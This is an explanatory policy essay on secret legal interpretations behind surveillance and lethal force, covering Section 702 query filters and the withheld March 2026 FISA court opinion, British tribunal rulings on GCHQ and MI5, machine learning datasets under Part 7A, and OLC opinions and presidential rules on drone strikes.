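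The FBI reported 7,413 queries for 2025, according to a letter to Congress cited in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The official annual report called this a slight increase. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report* describes the other agencies' numbers as relatively static. If press accounts of the March 2026 opinion are right, all these totals are also too low, because the FBI, the NSA and the CIA were using similar filters.

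The FBI had disagreed with the surveillance court about its records before. *In re DNI/AG 702(H) Certifications 2018*, an appeal that FindLaw reproduces, concerned whether the FBI had to record queries about Americans in a way that distinguished them from queries about foreigners. Congress had required a record of each query term used for an American, but the parties needed a second court to settle what the record had to show.

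### What is known about the March 2026 opinion

The best evidence about the opinion comes from people who have read it, but they can say little about it. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, confirmed in a public letter that the Justice Department had given Congress a classified opinion and order dated March 17, 2026, and that a declassification review was under way. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, reproduces the letter.

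Wyden has described the court's findings differently at different times. In a Senate speech on April 16, he said that the court had found "major compliance problems" that were "directly related" to Americans' constitutional rights (Wyden, 2026, *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms*). Two weeks later, he said that the court had found "serious violations" of those rights (The Intercept, 2026). His first description could fit a finding that an agency violated the Constitution or a finding only that it broke a statute meant to protect privacy.

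The link between the opinion and search filters comes from press reports. *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites two unnamed people who said the court had renewed the program. One of them said the judge had raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The New York Times and The Washington Post published similar accounts. In *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*, Starks (2026) wrote that the judge reportedly objected to a filtering system because analysts could use it to get information in a way that should count as a query about Americans.

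The Brennan Center infers from the two newspapers' reports that the FBI replaced its banned filter with a similar one, "seemingly with DOJ's blessing". If so, that approval matters. Justice Department lawyers discovered both the alert list in 2009 and the FBI's first filter in 2024, and they could do so because they disagreed with the agency about what the rule required. If they had accepted the new tool as lawful, they would have had no violation to report.

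The public does not know how the newer filters work, how many searches agents made with them, whose messages the agents read or whether anyone misused the filters. The government also has not disclosed whether the judge ordered changes to them or set a date for those changes.

### The government's position and its appeal

The government has defended Section 702 at length in public but has hardly mentioned the filters. Officials say that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the program. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) opposes a warrant requirement, arguing that a query is often the first step in assessing a threat, when an agency may not yet have the evidence a judge would need. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also supports the program. Himes (2026) wrote that Congress made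 56 reforms in 2024 and that he had seen "zero evidence of intentional abuse" since then. He may be right, but nobody audited the filter searches for abuse, and searches can violate the rules without anyone intending harm.

One plausible argument for treating filters differently from queries, which the government has not made publicly, is that an agent who may already read all of a foreign target's messages gets nothing new by sorting them by correspondent. But a target may have thousands of messages, and a filter lets an agent who would never read them all find one American's in a moment. In 2019 the Second Circuit raised a similar concern about queries, which it found troubling partly because they make it easier to gather wide-ranging information about one American whom the government knows it is investigating.

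The status of any appeal is unclear. On April 13 Wyden wrote that the administration was considering appealing the ruling instead of fixing the problems. Three days later he told the Senate that, according to press reports, it was appealing. Appeals from the surveillance court go to a special Court of Review, which also does most of its work in secret. A late October news report on the unpublished opinion mentions no decision on appeal.

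### The missed deadline

Section 702 was due to lapse in April 2026, and its supporters needed time to negotiate, so Wyden tried to use the deadline to get the opinion released. Cotton blocked his attempt to write declassification into a 45-day extension, as The American Prospect (2026) reported. On April 30, Wyden settled for a promise that Cotton and Warner would write to the Director of National Intelligence and the acting Attorney General. In their May 1 letter, they said they expected publication within 15 days.

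They had no power to enforce this, and May 15 passed without publication. *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, noted that the government still had to release the opinion within 180 days. On June 3 Wyden left a classified letter about the court's findings in the Senate's secure reading room and urged senators and their cleared staff to read it. Senators who read it could vote with some knowledge of the ruling but could not tell voters what was in it. That month Republicans also blocked a five-week extension with transparency conditions, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026).

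*Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the 180 days ran out on September 13. The government published the previous year's opinion within that limit, on September 12, 2025, 178 days after the judge issued it (ODNI, 2025).

On October 26, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote to Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, and to Attorney General Todd Blanche. Starks reported that Blanche had earlier promised to meet the deadline. A spokesperson for Warner told Starks that neither of Clayton's two predecessors had responded to the committee's request, but Warner expected Clayton to comply. ODNI and the Justice Department did not immediately answer Starks's questions.

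The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) requested the opinion under FOIA in October. It got no answer and sued ODNI on November 24. The suit could force the government to respond, but FOIA exempts classified material, so even if EPIC wins, the text it receives might be heavily redacted.

The USA FREEDOM Act was supposed to prevent another legal interpretation from staying secret for seven years, like the one behind the phone records program. It has partly worked: Congress received the opinion within weeks, the public knows it exists, and senators know when its publication was due. But the officials who must publish the opinion work for the administration whose agencies it criticizes, and they are almost three months past the deadline without any visible penalty.

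### How an expired law stays in force

Section 702 lapsed at the end of June 12, 2026, according to Masnick and Cushing on the blog Techdirt. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reported that day that President Trump had complicated the renewal by choosing the mortgage regulator Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Democrats then withdrew their support for an extension. Trump had also demanded that Congress pass a voting bill before he would sign an extension, according to *Wyden on Delay of Clayton Nomination Hearing*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

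Collection nevertheless continued, because the law allows a certification that the court has already approved to run until it expires, and companies must obey the government's demands until then. The Brennan Center calculates that this certification lasts until March 17, 2027. EPIC calls the order "the only legal document keeping the surveillance program alive". The order depends on a surviving provision of the statute, but no other current approval covers the program. The public cannot read the ruling that now authorizes the collection, or any conditions the judge attached to it.

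A lapse may also have little effect for longer than that. In his April letter, Wyden mentions the Patriot Act's power to collect business records, which expired more than six years ago. Through what he calls a loophole, the government more than quadrupled its warrantless collection under the expired power in a single year.

The Congressional Research Service's analysis suggests that after March 2027 the court would lack authority to approve a program of this kind again unless Congress acts, and the government would need a separate order for each target. Cotton and Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked the administration to look for other lawful ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft a new executive order. Much American surveillance abroad already takes place on presidential authority, without the surveillance court. Conducting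 more surveillance that way could leave even fewer people to check the rules.

In November Clayton, Blanche and the director of the CIA wrote to ask that the law be restored, but Congress had not renewed it by early December. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the newly elected Congress took office. The Democrats had just won both chambers, and Himes said openly that a renewal in the new year would be "a very different 702".

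More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding Section 702 to the bill so late that members would have little chance to debate it. Wyden wanted major reforms first, above all a warrant requirement. He told Sledge (2026), for *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to achieving them. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include Section 702. Lawmakers may well vote on it before they or their constituents can discuss the opinion openly.

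### Wyden's other warnings

Wyden says that another secret interpretation of Section 702, separate from the March ruling, directly affects Americans' privacy and that several administrations have relied on it. He has asked for its declassification for years. *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a March speech in which he predicted that people would be "stunned that it took so long". By mid-April the Director of National Intelligence had refused his latest request, and Wyden had left classified explanations for members of both chambers.

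The public does not know what the interpretation permits. Wyden's record is a reason to take his warning seriously, since he gave a similar one about the Patriot Act in 2011, two years before Snowden's leak exposed the phone records program. But outsiders cannot judge whether the interpretation is bad or whether publishing it would do harm.

Wyden's April letter also describes a secret limit on a public power. RISAA widened the range of businesses that must help with Section 702 surveillance, and Wyden believes the law could reach anyone with access to a router or a server. The Biden administration promised to use the power only in a narrow set of circumstances, which it kept secret. Wyden points out that this promise does not bind the Trump administration. Because the limit is secret, the public would not learn if a president dropped it.

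In the April 16 speech, Wyden turned to artificial intelligence. He quoted the chief executive of a large AI company, whom he did not name, on the records that agencies can buy about people's movements, web browsing and associations. Each record reveals little, but AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of any person's life, automatically and for very large numbers of people. Wyden had asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyze Americans' data collected in bulk, and he said "None of them denied" it.

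That is weaker than an admission that agencies are doing so. A general-purpose model can analyze almost any text, so a company could hardly deny the possibility unless its contract or software ruled it out. Wyden asked about bulk data in general and did not claim that agencies were running AI on Section 702 messages.

If they did, the problem with the filters would probably return and be harder to resolve. An agent might ask a model to summarize a foreign target's contacts and receive a page about an American whose name she never entered. RISAA's duties are tied to queries about Americans, so someone would have to decide whether this request counted as one. If engineers decided that when they designed the log, a judge might not learn of the question for years.

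### Who can challenge the searches

The government normally does not tell people when it collects or searches their messages under Section 702, which makes it very hard for them to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, arguing that their work with foreigners made it likely that the government was intercepting their messages. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four because they could not show that interception had happened or was "certainly impending". This is the ruling that the ACLU got around with Snowden's leaked order.

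Even a challenge with better evidence can be dismissed. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the NSA's searches of internet traffic entering and leaving the country. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that could harm national security. Reason (2023) reported that the Supreme Court refused to review the decision. Technology companies can object to the demands they receive, and some have. Wyden doubts that they will resist now, when they are competing for the administration's favor and the public cannot see whether they try.

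The main exception is a criminal trial, because prosecutors must tell a defendant if they plan to use evidence from Section 702 surveillance. Even then, defendants depend heavily on the government to tell them, as the case of Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, shows. The authorities arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey, on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and was sentenced to 15 years. The government revealed only after he was in prison that some of its evidence came from earlier surveillance under Section 702.

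He withdrew his plea, later pleaded guilty again, and kept the right to challenge the surveillance on appeal. The Second Circuit held that the government could lawfully collect an American's messages with a foreign target without a warrant. But it treated a later query as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It sent the case back to the trial court to find out what queries the FBI had run.

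In February 2025 the trial court became the first federal court to hold that a query about an American presumptively requires a warrant. The government invoked a foreign intelligence exception, but the judge noted that the queries had taken place over many months and saw no sign that seeking a warrant would have interfered. The court still let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had followed approved procedures in good faith. The surveillance court had reached the opposite conclusion about warrants in 2024. A second appeal was pending in late March 2026.

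Hasbajrami could challenge the searches because he was on trial, the government eventually notified him, and the trial court could ask for a list of the queries. An American whose name an agent selected in a filter would probably have none of these advantages. If the FBI kept no record of the search, even prosecutors might not know about it.

The surveillance court's outside advocates could raise such questions without a plaintiff, but RISAA weakened them. Goitein testified that the law limited the issues they may address and favored former government staff in their selection.

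The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which found the phone records program unlawful in 2014, can inspect classified programs without waiting for someone to sue. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum, so the board could not issue its own findings. *IC Oversight & Authorities* (2026), an anonymous digest of intelligence news, mentions a more recent report in which the board's staff largely supported the program and put the FBI's compliance with its query rules at 98.5 percent. If that figure comes from the FBI's logged queries, it leaves out the searches that the court objected to.

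## British courts and the spy agencies' undisclosed safeguards

A British court can find a surveillance program unlawful because the public cannot read the government's interpretation of the law. No American court struck down the phone records program on that ground. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which has effect in British law through the Human Rights Act 1998, protects private life and correspondence. A government may interfere with them only if it acts "in accordance with the law" and the interference is necessary for a purpose such as national security.

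The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which interprets the Convention, requires officials' powers to have a basis in law, and that law must be accessible and foreseeable. A law is accessible if the people it affects can find it, and foreseeable if they can tell from it roughly when and how officials may act. A statute that let a minister intercept messages for any reason would fail this test.

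Taken literally, foreseeability would put an end to secret surveillance, because a suspect who could predict a wiretap would stay off the phone. The Strasbourg court therefore relaxed it in *Malone v UK*, about phone tapping, and *Leander v Sweden*, about security vetting. People need not be able to foresee precisely what checks the security police will make on them, but the law must give an "adequate indication" of what officials may do. For interception, the court listed six matters that a statute should cover:

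- the offences that can justify it
- whose phones officials may tap
- how long they may listen
- how they examine, use and store the material
- what precautions they take when sharing it
- when they must erase it

This comes close to Manes's distinction between a rule and its application, except that here a court enforces it.

### Liberty v GCHQ

After Snowden's leaks in 2013, Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other human rights groups brought a case against Britain's intelligence agencies, including GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The case went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for complaints about surveillance. Among other things, the groups objected that the agencies could receive messages the NSA had collected under Section 702, with no published rules on what they could request or how they had to handle what they received. An email between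 two people in Britain may travel through the United States, so the NSA could have British messages to share.

In *Liberty/Privacy No 1* (2014), Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal assumed that the groups' allegations were true and asked whether such surveillance would be lawful. Unlike the plaintiffs in the US Supreme Court case *Clapper v. Amnesty*, the groups therefore did not have to prove that anyone had intercepted their messages. This allowed the lawyers to argue about the law in public for five days while the government continued to refuse to confirm or deny most of the facts.

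The agencies said they had detailed internal rules but could not safely publish them. Their barrister called these rules the arrangements "below the waterline". The judges examined the rules in a one-day closed hearing, without the claimants, to find out whether they were adequate and whether the government could publish any of them. A barrister assisting the tribunal argued from the claimants' point of view and pressed for disclosure.

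The government then agreed to release a short summary of the safeguards. Under them, the agencies could ask a foreign government for unanalysed intercepted messages in two situations. In the first, a British warrant already covered the messages but the agencies could not get them under that warrant. In the second, the agencies had no warrant, but the request was not a deliberate attempt to get around British law and the Secretary of State had personally decided on it. The government said it had never made a request of the second kind. The agencies also had to handle whatever they received under the same internal rules as messages they intercepted themselves.

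On December 5, 2014, the tribunal ruled that the arrangements were lawful. It found the hidden rules adequate and the public material, which now included the summary, a sufficient "signpost" to them. It left open whether the agencies had been acting lawfully before they released the summary.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in *Liberty & Others v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2015) that the regime under which GCHQ obtained information from the Americans had contravened the European Convention on Human Rights until the agencies' safeguards were disclosed, "but now complies". The government had argued that the public already knew enough, because Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had reported in July 2013 that a minister's warrant was in place each time GCHQ sought such information. The tribunal agreed with Privacy International that nobody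 could tell from this whether any rule required the warrants. The public knew that arrangements existed but not what they contained. According to Bernal's *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*, this was the first complaint against the intelligence services that the tribunal had upheld in fifteen years.

### Whether a summary was enough

Simonsen (2015), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*, called this a "hollow victory" because the agencies could carry on much as before and the government had cured years of illegality by publishing a few paragraphs. The claimants had already objected that the summary did not identify the documents it was based on. They also argued that rules outside any statute or parliamentary code could change at an "executive whim", and that the judges should not consider the undisclosed rules at all. Eric King of Privacy International complained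 in the New Law Journal of "secret interpretations of secret laws".

The tribunal had answered most of this in its December judgment. The judges had read the documents and heard the evidence behind the summary, and were satisfied that the summary was accurate and the rest was too sensitive to publish. In their view, Strasbourg's case law let them take unpublished rules into account as long as the public part showed how much discretion officials had and how they would use it. They thought "whim" a somewhat unfair word, since officials are never entirely free to change such arrangements. They also relied on independent oversight, which kept the arrangements under review.

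Releasing the summary also helped expose a gap in the rules. British law restricted how the agencies could search bulk intercepts for the messages of a person known to be in Britain. Privacy International's barrister, who had not been in the closed hearings, pointed out that this protection might not apply if the agencies ever asked a foreign government for messages without a warrant. The tribunal decided that the agencies needed a procedure for such cases, and the government then confirmed that the Secretary of State would have to approve any such search personally. Privacy International accepted that this safeguard now existed but argued, and the tribunal agreed, that it had not existed before December 2014.

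In June 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal considered what the agencies had done with the claimants' messages. Its *Amended Open Determination* (2015) found that GCHQ had lawfully intercepted one group's emails but had overlooked the time limit that its internal policies set for keeping them. The group could not have complained about this breach, because it did not know about the limit or that GCHQ had its emails.

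The tribunal had a good answer to the charge that it had taken the agencies' word for everything, but a weaker one to the complaint that secrecy carried little penalty. A government that published nothing risked only a declaration that its past practice had been unlawful, and it could wait until someone sued before releasing a summary. Without Snowden's leaks, the groups would probably not have known what to sue over. GCHQ described the ruling as being about a "discrete and purely historical issue".

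### Bulk datasets and the European court

The tribunal reached a similar conclusion on October 17, 2016, in a case about the agencies' use of bulk personal datasets and bulk communications data. Bulk personal datasets are large files about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies. Bulk communications data are records of who contacted whom and when. The tribunal held that both practices had breached Article 8 until the government publicly acknowledged them in 2015, and that they complied afterwards.

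The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg was more demanding. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided on May 25, 2021, it accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but only with "end-to-end safeguards". An agency intrudes further as it moves from collecting messages to selecting some and reading them, so each stage needs its own protection. An independent body must authorize the interception at the start, and independent supervisors must be able to check it during and afterward.

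The court unanimously found that Britain's bulk interception system violated Article 8, as CR-online's *EHCR, Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* records. The system failed because ministers authorized interception without independent approval, warrant applications did not set out the categories of "selectors" (the search terms that pick out messages), and staff could use selectors tied to a particular person without prior internal authorization. The tribunal had declared the same system lawful in 2014. Voorhoof (2021), in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, adds that the system had also failed to protect journalists' sources, and that Parliament had replaced it with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 by the time of the ruling. Under that act, a minister's warrant generally needs a judge's approval too, an arrangement known as the "double lock".

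The European court did not overturn the tribunal's ruling on messages from foreign agencies, the part of the case that the summary had settled. Four of the judges dissented on that point in a joint opinion in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues, 2021). Another weakness of the judgment is that, according to the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021), the court no longer treats access to collected data as a separate interference with privacy. In the United States, the Second Circuit had considered queries separately from collection.

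### What MI5 did not tell the judges

In defending secret safeguards, the tribunal assumed that the agencies followed them and would tell the judges if they did not. For years, MI5, the domestic security service, failed to follow its safeguards and did not tell the judges.

MI5's rules required it to review the personal data it held and delete what it no longer needed. On January 30, 2023, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that at least one MI5 computer system had lacked proper safeguards for this since late 2014, and that MI5 had therefore held large amounts of data unlawfully, as Brick Court Chambers (2023), a barristers' practice, reports. For security reasons, the tribunal calls the system only "TE", for "technology environment", in its open judgment.

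According to the barristers Milford and Bethell (2023), MI5 had already conceded that it broke the safeguards between 2016 and 2019 and should have reported this. It did not brief the commissioner who oversees it until early 2019, more than four years after the failings began. According to Privacy International's *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* (2023), the tribunal found "very serious failings" at MI5's highest levels. It also found that Home Secretaries had acted unlawfully in relation to the surveillance warrants they issued to MI5. Privacy International says the Home Secretaries ignored signs of the problem.

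According to Liberty's *Landmark Snoopers’ Charter ruling exposes years of rule-breaking by MI5* (2023), MI5 had also failed to give the judges all the relevant facts in Privacy International's earlier claim about bulk datasets, breaching its duty of candour to the court. In February 2023 Privacy International asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to reopen its 2016 and 2018 rulings and to find that MI5's handling of bulk data had been unlawful until 2019.

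The finding that MI5 retained data unlawfully weakens the tribunal's best argument in *Liberty v GCHQ*, that the public can trust a summary because judges have seen the rest. In December 2014 the judges said their closed hearings had satisfied them about how the agencies stored and destroyed intercepted material. MI5's unlawful retention began at about that time. The 2014 case did not examine the TE system, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. But a court that reads policies and hears witnesses can learn what the rule is without learning whether the computers follow it, as happened to Judge Walton with the NSA's alert list.

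### Datasets for machine learning

Under the 2016 act, an agency needed a double-lock warrant, renewed every six months, to keep any bulk personal dataset, even a telephone directory. The agencies wanted lighter rules, partly so that they could train machine learning systems. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) give the example of a model that learns to spot weapons in photographs and sorts images before human experts look at them. The Home Office argues that training differs from ordinary intelligence work because nobody searches the data for information about a particular person. In *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023), Lord Anderson conditionally supported the proposal.

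The amended law created a separate system, Part 7A, for datasets, such as collections of news articles, in which people "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". To decide whether a dataset qualifies, officials consider what the data are, whether the people concerned made them public or agreed to publication, whether an editor checked the data, how widely known they are and how much others have already used them.

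A judge normally has to approve each dataset, but an agency can instead ask a judge to approve a whole category. If the judge agrees, the agency's head, or an official acting for the head, can authorize any dataset that fits the category without going back to the judge. The judge reviews whether the privacy test is met, not whether the agency needs the data. Authorizations last a year.

The most disputed passage is in *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), the code of practice for Part 7A. It allows the intended use of the data to affect the privacy test. Data that would not routinely qualify for the lighter rules may qualify if the agency will use them only to develop capabilities, such as building and testing machine learning models. An agency can also define a category of data by that purpose, but then needs separate authorization to use the data for anything else.

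Sir Brian Leveson, the retired judge who leads the watchdog, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), disagrees with part of this reasoning. In the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), he accepts that the use of the data is relevant, but not that training a model necessarily lowers anyone's expectation of privacy. Depending on the model's purpose, he writes, "it might actually suggest the contrary". This seems right. A model that recognizes rifles reveals little about the people in its training photographs, but one that identifies anonymous writers by their style could expose people who were never in the dataset. The code also requires an agency to destroy all copies, extracts and summaries of data it no longer needs, but leaves open whether a model trained on the data counts as any of these.

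### What the code publishes and what stays secret

Far more of the rule is public than in 2014, including the test, the factors, who decides and how long a decision lasts. The agencies must also have regard to the code whatever their unpublished guidance says. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* nevertheless criticized the drafts for leaving too much ambiguity and room for arbitrary decisions.

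The code does not require the agencies to publish their categories, which determine how often a judge sees a dataset. Each agency reports every year to the Secretary of State, who reports on the categories to the Intelligence and Security Committee. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) says its work on the bill strengthened this monitoring. The agencies must also count the datasets they authorize without a judge and keep the figures for the commissioner. He may include them in his public report, but the Prime Minister can remove material that would harm national security.

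Leveson's report, which Parliament published on December 16, 2025, suggests that the categories need scrutiny. Shortly before Part 7A took effect in October 2024, the agencies showed IPCO some draft applications, and IPCO raised concerns about how they defined the categories. Leveson also objected when the Home Office encouraged agencies to follow the draft codes before the public consultation had ended and before Parliament had approved them.

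In 2024, under the older rules, the judges refused one of 90 applications for warrants covering a class of bulk datasets and none of the 69 for specific datasets. Few refusals could mean careful applications or lenient judges. Across all the powers, the judges asked for more information in 93 cases, and most of those applicants then provided enough information or revised their requests.

IPCO has also decided which uses of AI it will inspect. They include helping officials apply for surveillance powers, analyzing the data they obtain and managing its deletion, even if the AI is only a feature of an ordinary office program. Inspectors now use this framework, but the report's chapter on technology contains no findings on any particular system. IPCO's budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4 percent.

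Even the watchdog cannot always get the information it needs. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show Leveson certain documents, the first refusal of this kind by any public authority, and released them only in September 2024, after he challenged the decision. The 2024 law also lets agencies examine datasets held by an outside organization without taking a copy. Leveson warns that checking these searches afterwards may often be technically impossible, or undesirable because the agencies do not want to leave a record of whom they looked up. His report covers only the first eleven weeks of Part 7A, and by August 2026 IPCO had not published a later annual report.

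## The legal opinions and secret rules behind US drone and boat strikes

American courts have mostly declined to review the rules on killing people abroad, whereas Britain's tribunal could read the spy agencies' hidden safeguards and rule on whether they were lawful. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher living in Yemen, asked a federal court when the government could kill a US citizen, because officials had reportedly put his son on a target list. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, holding that the father could not sue on his son's behalf and that such decisions belonged to the president and Congress. An American drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki on September 30, 2011.

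Lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had concluded that the strike would be legal. Presidents have since issued orders on who may approve such strikes and how sure they must be of the target, and Congress has attached secret conditions to the funding. People choose the targets and control the aircraft from a distance, so these rules govern remote force, not AI.

### Why agencies follow OLC

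Statutes give the Attorney General the job of advising the president and the agencies on the law, and the Attorney General has delegated most of that job to OLC. Agencies treat the advice as binding mainly because of custom. Watzel (2026), the OLC lawyer who supervises the office's responses to FOIA requests, explains in the sworn *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* that agencies follow OLC's view of what they may lawfully do "by Executive Branch custom and practice".

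Officials also have a practical reason to rely on an opinion. The Justice Department decides whom to prosecute for federal crimes, and it is unlikely to charge someone for doing what its own lawyers had called legal. An opinion that permits a strike therefore removes much of the legal risk for those who carry it out, though it does not order anyone to do so.

### The opinion on killing al-Awlaki

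David Barron, OLC's acting head, wrote a short opinion in February 2010 and signed the main one on July 16. The New York Times later reported that he and a colleague grew uneasy about the first version after reading a legal blog's discussion of a statute against killing Americans abroad. The blogger had not seen the secret memo but had raised, more or less by luck, a question it had not properly addressed.

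Barron began the second opinion with that statute, which makes it a crime for an American to murder another American abroad. Murder means an unlawful killing, so a soldier who kills an enemy in battle does not commit murder, because the state has authorized the killing. Barron found no sign that Congress had meant to remove this "public authority" defense when it passed the statute in 1994.

Barron then had to show that the government had such authority over al-Awlaki. In 2001 Congress had authorized force against the organizations responsible for the September 11 attacks. Barron concluded that this authorization covered al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. Intelligence officials described al-Awlaki as a leader of the branch who helped to plan attacks on the United States. Barron did not think citizenship protected al-Awlaki, since the Supreme Court had held in 2004 that the military could detain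 an American who fought for the enemy.

Barron reasoned that the armed conflict with al-Qaeda could extend beyond Afghanistan to Yemen, where one of the group's branches was preparing attacks. The laws of war would still apply, so the attackers had to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and accept al-Awlaki's surrender if he offered it. Barron reached a similar conclusion about the CIA, whose officers are not soldiers, though the government has blacked out much of that reasoning.

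The last obstacle was the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking a person's life without due process of law. Barron weighed al-Awlaki's interest in staying alive against the government's interest in protecting other people. He concluded that the Constitution did not require a hearing if senior officials had found that al-Awlaki posed a continuing and imminent threat and that capturing him was not feasible.

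Much of this is conventional legal reasoning, and a reader who accepts that the United States was at war with al-Qaeda in Yemen may accept most of the rest. The harder questions are factual. Officials decided in private that al-Awlaki had moved from preaching to planning attacks and that the threat was imminent. A Justice Department summary of the reasoning, known as the white paper, defined "imminent" broadly and did not require clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

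### How the opinion became public

The ACLU and two New York Times reporters sued for the opinion under FOIA. In January 2013 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against them but complained of the "Alice-in-Wonderland" nature of her own decision. A month later NBC News published the leaked white paper.

The Second Circuit reversed the ruling in April 2014. According to Clayton and Aronoff (2026), in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the government's brief in the boat strike case, the court relied on public statements by senior officials and on the white paper, which the government had by then confirmed as genuine. In the court's view, the government had given up its right to withhold a legal analysis it had already described in such detail. The operational facts stayed secret, but the rest of the memo became public on June 23, 2014, almost four years after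 Barron signed it and nearly three years after al-Awlaki's death.

Some senators had read the opinion earlier because they could hold up nominations. The White House let the intelligence committees see it in February 2013, when it needed the Senate to confirm John Brennan as CIA director. In May 2014, the White House let all senators read it before they voted to make Barron a judge.

### "Working law" and its limits

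The Second Circuit's reasoning helps requesters only if officials have said a great deal in public or somebody has leaked information. FOIA lawyers also rely on the "working law" doctrine. FOIA lets an agency withhold internal advice so that officials can discuss options freely before they decide. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that this protection does not extend to an agency's working law, the rules and interpretations it actually applies. If an agency openly adopts legal advice as its policy, that advice can become working law too, and the agency may have to release it.

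Courts have usually rejected the argument that every binding OLC opinion qualifies. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington let the government withhold an OLC opinion written for the FBI, even though the requesters called it controlling. The Second Circuit followed that decision in 2015, when it considered more opinions on targeted killing. In 2019 it let the government withhold an entire opinion on a surveillance program that was no longer secret.

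The courts distinguish between what an agency may do and what it chooses to do. OLC can tell the FBI that a practice is lawful, but the FBI decides whether to adopt it, so judges treat the opinion as advice. The distinction makes sense when the agency rejects the option, but it is much less convincing once the agency has acted, because the opinion then marks the legal limit of what its staff are doing.

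Another group sued to make OLC publish opinions without waiting for individual requests, but the judge in *Campaign for Accountability v. United States Department of Justice* dismissed most of its claims in two rulings. Requesters must therefore usually pursue one document at a time, and they must first find out that it exists.

### The presidents' rules for strikes

On May 22, 2013, President Obama issued a general procedure for choosing targets, which Barron's opinion had not done. It covered strikes outside both the United States and "areas of active hostilities", meaning places the government treated as war zones. Officials needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill civilians. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. The White House published a summary the next day but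 withheld the text until August 2016, when the ACLU's lawsuit led to its release.

The summary left out at least one important exception. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2015 that Obama had secretly excused the CIA from the imminent threat requirement in Pakistan. That January, a CIA strike there had killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The operators had been nearly certain that no civilians were in the compound. The standard governs how confident officials must be, so they can meet it honestly and still be wrong. The government discovered this mistake itself, and Obama announced it.

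A president could also avoid Obama's rules by declaring a place an area of active hostilities, where they did not apply. President Trump did this for parts of Yemen and Somalia in March 2017, then replaced the rules altogether that October. The new rules removed the requirement of an imminent threat and let commanders approve individual strikes within plans for each country. They kept near certainty that civilians would not be harmed as the general standard but allowed exceptions. Biden administration officials later found that in some countries this standard covered women and children, while a weaker standard of "reasonable certainty" applied to adult men.

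The Trump administration would not confirm that these rules existed. Ramos (2020) recounts in *American Civil Liberties Union et al v. Department of Defense et al* that The New York Times reported the change in the autumn of 2017, and that two years later the Pentagon mentioned the new policy in a published report on an ambush that killed four American soldiers. Ramos ruled against the government in October 2020, and the Biden administration released a redacted text the following April.

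President Biden had suspended the rules on his first day in office, so the public never saw them while they were in force. His version, from October 2022, restored the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians of either sex, and generally required the president to approve each new target. The government released it after about nine months, again in response to a lawsuit.

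CBS News reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had relaxed Biden's limits, giving commanders more freedom to order strikes and widening the range of people they could target. The Pentagon did not publish his directive at the time. In July 2025 Trump signed another directive, authorizing military force against Latin American drug cartels. The government withheld the entire document when the ACLU requested it.

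| Document | Date issued | Redacted text published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLC opinion on al-Awlaki | July 2010 | June 2014 | 3.9 years |
| Obama's strike rules | May 2013 | August 2016 | 3.2 years |
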